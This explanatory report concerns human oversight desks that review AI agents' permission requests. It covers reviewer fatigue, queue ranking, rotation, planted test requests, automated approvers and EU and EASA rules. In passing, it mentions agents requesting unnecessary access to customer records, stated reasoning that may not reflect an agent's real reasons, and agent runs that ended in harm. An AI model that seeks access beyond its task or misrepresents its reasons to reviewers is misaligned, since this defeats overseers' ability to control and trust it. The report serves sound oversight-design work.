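Turan makes clear that this is a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed that the reviewer gets worse with each request, and the best share falls below 100% because of that assumption. Nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers of agent actions decline, and real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. Two thirds of the actions in the model needed approval or refusal, probably a far higher share than reviewers would see in practice.

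The result also depends on the order of the requests. In the formula, an extra request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one, so if the reviewer could always take the riskiest requests first, adding harmless ones at the end would not raise the risk of a dangerous one getting through. If a break restored the reviewer's reliability, the desk could escalate more requests. The model is therefore a reason to pay attention to ranking and rotation as well as to the number of requests.

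### Ranking requests

Cockpit alerting systems rank problems by how soon the crew must know and act. Permission requests from AI agents need a different ranking, because an agent that has asked for permission has usually stopped work and can wait. Reviewers should first take the requests that could do the most harm and would be hardest to undo. A request to send customer records to another company should come before a request to change the wording of a web page, even if the web page request has waited longer.

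Some requests are still urgent. A security agent may be trying to block an attack in progress, or another agent may be halfway through moving a database. These requests need a time limit and a safe action for the software to take when the limit expires.

If the review queue grows too long, the desk can keep agents from starting new work. There is no real equivalent of this pause in flight. The company loses time during a pause, so managers may press reviewers to hurry. The company should decide in advance how long the queue must be to justify a pause.

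A shared fault can still overwhelm the reviewers. If an expired password makes 100 agents ask for help at once, two reviewers taking three minutes per request would need two and a half hours to answer them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the dangers of systems with many agents. A single message, like the cockpit's umbrella message, can group the requests and ask for one decision about the password. Reviewers must still be able to open the group in case one request has a different cause.

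### Rotating the reviewers

With three people for two seats and a change every 30 minutes, each reviewer works for an hour and then takes a half-hour break, well within the two-hour limits common in air traffic control. Each seat receives 12 requests an hour. At the original desk, where three reviewers shared 120 requests an hour, each would have reached 50 requests after 75 minutes. Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, although fatigue may not have been the reason.

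AI reviewers can rotate as air traffic controllers do, but their handovers differ. A controller's replacement has to learn the whole traffic situation, while a reviewer's replacement mainly needs to know what each agent is trying to do. Reviewers should hand over between requests, and one person should handle related requests from the same agent where possible. Otherwise a reviewer may approve the last step of a plan without having seen the steps that made it dangerous.

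Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend both enforced breaks and rotation between work with and without AI. Reviewers could spend some of their time away from the queue writing code themselves, much as pilots practise flying by hand. This would help them keep their skills, but it is not rest, so the schedule has to include breaks as well. No experiment has yet shown which schedule helps people catch the most dangerous agent actions.

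Reviewers may have too little to do at night. If requests fall to two an hour, they could check a sample of the actions the software allowed during the day. This is closer to their usual task than paperwork is, and it may reveal errors in the filter.

### Measuring detection with planted requests

If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, an eight-hour shift of 960 requests includes about one dangerous request. The company could need months to learn whether its reviewers catch such requests, and it might never discover some that they missed. To test reviewers more often, it can plant dangerous requests, as airport security companies plant images of weapons in baggage scans. The method transfers almost directly from baggage screening because software can display a planted request and discard it whatever the reviewer decides.

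About 192 requests reach the reviewers in a shift. Adding 4 planted requests to each shift would give 100 tests in 25 shifts, or about a month, which is enough to estimate the desk's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The results would be too imprecise to rank the three reviewers, because each would have had only about 33 tests, and a reviewer who caught 27 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 66% to 91%.

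The company should also plant harmless requests that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers refuse safe actions. If the software chooses the time of each test at random, the same records can show whether detection falls during a reviewer's turn at the desk. However, all tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and an agent may do something that nobody anticipated.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The right response depends on why the reviewer missed it, since a break may help someone who is tired but won't help someone who did not understand the command. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for the tests instead of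 real dangers.

Someone other than the reviewers should act on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people stop individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and change the system. If a reviewer notices that one agent keeps asking for unnecessary access to customer records, the systemic overseer can remove that access so that nobody has to judge the request again.

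### Differences between pilots and reviewers

Airline pilots hold a licence and train on the type of aircraft they fly, and a new aircraft computer needs approval before an airline can use it. Reviewers of AI agents need no licence, and the system they supervise may change much more often. A company may give its agents a new model overnight, and what reviewers learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one. The company should then measure again how well reviewers detect mistakes and not rely on earlier results.

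Analysts can estimate a pilot's workload before a cockpit exists because they can list the pilot's tasks in advance. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure. The list of consequences used to sort requests is only a partial substitute, because steps that are harmless on their own can do damage together, for example when an agent copies a password into a file and later publishes that file.

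Pilots have a set procedure for most aircraft failures, while a person reviewing an AI agent's actions often has to judge whether an action is a good idea. This difference is smaller in emergencies such as those on the 737 MAX and Qantas flight 32, where the crews had to work out which alerts to trust. Those emergencies are a better guide to supervising agents than a routine engine failure, and they support giving reviewers more time and showing them the cause of a problem.

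Agents write faster than people read, so no affordable number of supervisors could follow every step. But software has another advantage over aircraft, because people or agents can often undo what it has done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposed YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent reverse its changes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports 102 dangerous runs with YoloFS and no approver. The agent reversed something in 66 of these runs, 3 of which ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing.

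Agents probably reversed their changes when they noticed a problem, so the comparison does not show how much undoing helps by itself. Even with the file system, about a third of the runs ended in harm. A file system also cannot recall an email or a payment. The results still suggest that a company should make actions reversible where it can and save its reviewers' time for actions it cannot undo.

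The person supervising an agent is often the one who wants its work finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles, so that nobody approves an action they benefit from. A separate desk achieves this, but its reviewers know less about the task than the developer who assigned it, and may approve a change that the developer would have recognised as wrong. For the most serious requests, the company could require approval from both the desk and the developer, though this would add delay.

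### The case for designing around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight damages the abilities it requires. Neither testing agents beforehand nor reading their final output reliably catches errors in their actions, so someone has to supervise them while they work. Current products put that burden on users, who face long, rapid streams of information and repeated approval requests. As in Bainbridge's argument, users who do less of the work themselves lose the skill and knowledge they need to step in, and the habit of questioning what they see.

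Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Developers train many AI systems on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and a developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, training will produce more such summaries. Those summaries make careful review even harder, so the next approvals are less informative. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and have not measured it. A company can guard against it by training only on approvals that an independent reviewer has checked.

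Their remedy is for developers to build tools that make people think at the right moments, and for organisations that use agents to provide training, breaks and suitable incentives. Reviewers could record their own decision on a serious request before seeing the agent's recommendation. Tools could group related changes into one review. Managers should not reward reviewers for the number of requests they process.

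These measures take time. If writing down a first decision adds 30 seconds to each of the 24 requests, the two reviewers' combined workload rises from 72 to 84 minutes an hour, which is exactly the 70% ceiling. A company that adds such steps without reducing requests or hiring staff may cause the overload it wants to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often as part of a longer plan. They don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong one. They agree that better tools are necessary, but think tools cannot fix long hours or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

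The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence that skills decline comes from users' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that months of reviewing agents makes someone worse at reviewing them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which suggests that many people would be poor reviewers before any decline set in. Several of the proposed measures, including breaks and planted errors, would be sensible whether or not skills decline, but nobody has tested the whole set together.

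### The case for giving routine review to software

Software does not get tired, and it can read a long script much faster than a person can. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. On this view, asking people to approve routine actions wastes their time and gives a false impression of safety. A company should let software decide on most actions and have its staff set limits, investigate failures and make the few decisions that need knowledge of the business.

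The strength of this case depends on the software. *Shall We Approve?* compares several automated approvers, including one called CARE. On one set of test tasks, CARE blocked at least one command in 53.3% of the tasks. On another set, it blocked the harmful command in only 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions, so it did not distinguish dangerous tasks from harmless ones in that test.

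Turan's filter also performed poorly, because it could stop every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one as well. A stronger language model improved the results only slightly. Turan had chosen difficult actions, so the filter would probably do better on everyday requests. The result supports letting software decide on routine actions, but not assuming that it can handle unusual ones.

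Letting software make the decision also changes how much evidence a company needs. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out a principle for the AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. If people rely on the output without verifying it, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. By that principle, a filter that only advises reviewers needs less evidence than one that decides alone. But a reviewer who approves almost everything is not verifying the filter's output, even if that is the reviewer's job.

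The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people see fewer requests. They still disagree mainly about whether well-supported reviewers can catch enough serious, unfamiliar actions to justify the interruption. To test whether its reviewers are worth keeping, a company can give the same planted requests to the software, to the reviewers and to both together, and see whether the reviewers catch serious dangers that the software misses.

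### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 requires the providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

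- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

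Article 14 has no workload test and sets no limit on requests per hour, minimum time for a decision, ceiling on utilisation or detection rate that reviewers must reach. Its one numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

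Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broad, but a regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if reviewers have 15 seconds for a decision that needs three minutes. The American rule on airline crews is just as broad, but aviation evaluators also have a list of workload factors and a procedure for test flights. Article 14 has neither, so a company preparing for it could compensate by keeping records of reviewers' workload and their results on planted test cases.

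The duty does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and marking exams, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027; most would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

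Many review desks will never come under Article 14. The act lists uses like the grading system that Faas and colleagues tested, but it normally doesn't list uses like an agent that repairs a shopping website. Such an agent can still delete a company's data, so the legal category is a poor guide to how much oversight a company needs to protect itself.

### EASA's guidance on AI in aviation

Article 14 does not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, the act amends Europe's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI take account of the same requirements. EASA is now turning these requirements into aviation specifications. Its main documents differ in status and scope.

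| Document | Date | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Plan | EASA's overall approach and levels of AI |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Early guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Trustworthiness of AI, in response to the AI Act |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft for comment | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques |

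EASA divides AI into levels by what is left for the person to do. At Level 1, AI helps people gather information or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, it works with little or no human involvement in real time. The review desk would span more than one level, because some actions wait for a person's approval, while others pass the filter and may get no human attention. The company would therefore have to assign a level to each kind of action rather than to the whole system.

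The 2024 concept paper is the most detailed of these on the human role, although EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. It treats section 25.1302, the existing rule on cockpit equipment, as a valid starting point for Level 1 and adds objectives for Level 2. It also lists workload management as a human-factors theme. Air traffic control has a weaker regulatory starting point, because the European regulation on that work has no human-factors requirements for equipment design.

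A detailed explanation may help people understand a decision but takes effort to read, so EASA wants designers to weigh the benefit against the effort. Explanations should be brief when time is short and can be fuller when workload is low, with more detail available on request. The desk could apply this by first showing a reviewer what a command would change and whether anyone can undo it, then letting the reviewer open the agent's reasons if needed. The paper also calls for recording the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with people, which would help the desk's systemic overseer find recurring problems.

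The November 2025 proposal would give some of this work a stronger legal basis. It responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. EASA intends it for the areas of aviation that the act identifies and could extend it to others. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas.

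EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3, where the person may be in another place or absent, and more AI techniques, including systems that learn by trial and error. Remote supervision is more like supervising AI from a desk than cockpit work is. In the 2024 paper, EASA had already described a person on the ground who manages several drones and overrides them only when needed, and expected this to require a very large change in job design.

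EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The company would have to show that the desk's two reviewers can handle 24 requests in an ordinary hour and can cope when 100 agents send requests at once. It would find it harder to meet EASA's objective that explanations be valid. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its action. Until developers can fix that, reviewers should give more weight to an independent record of what a command would do than to the agent's account of why it is needed.
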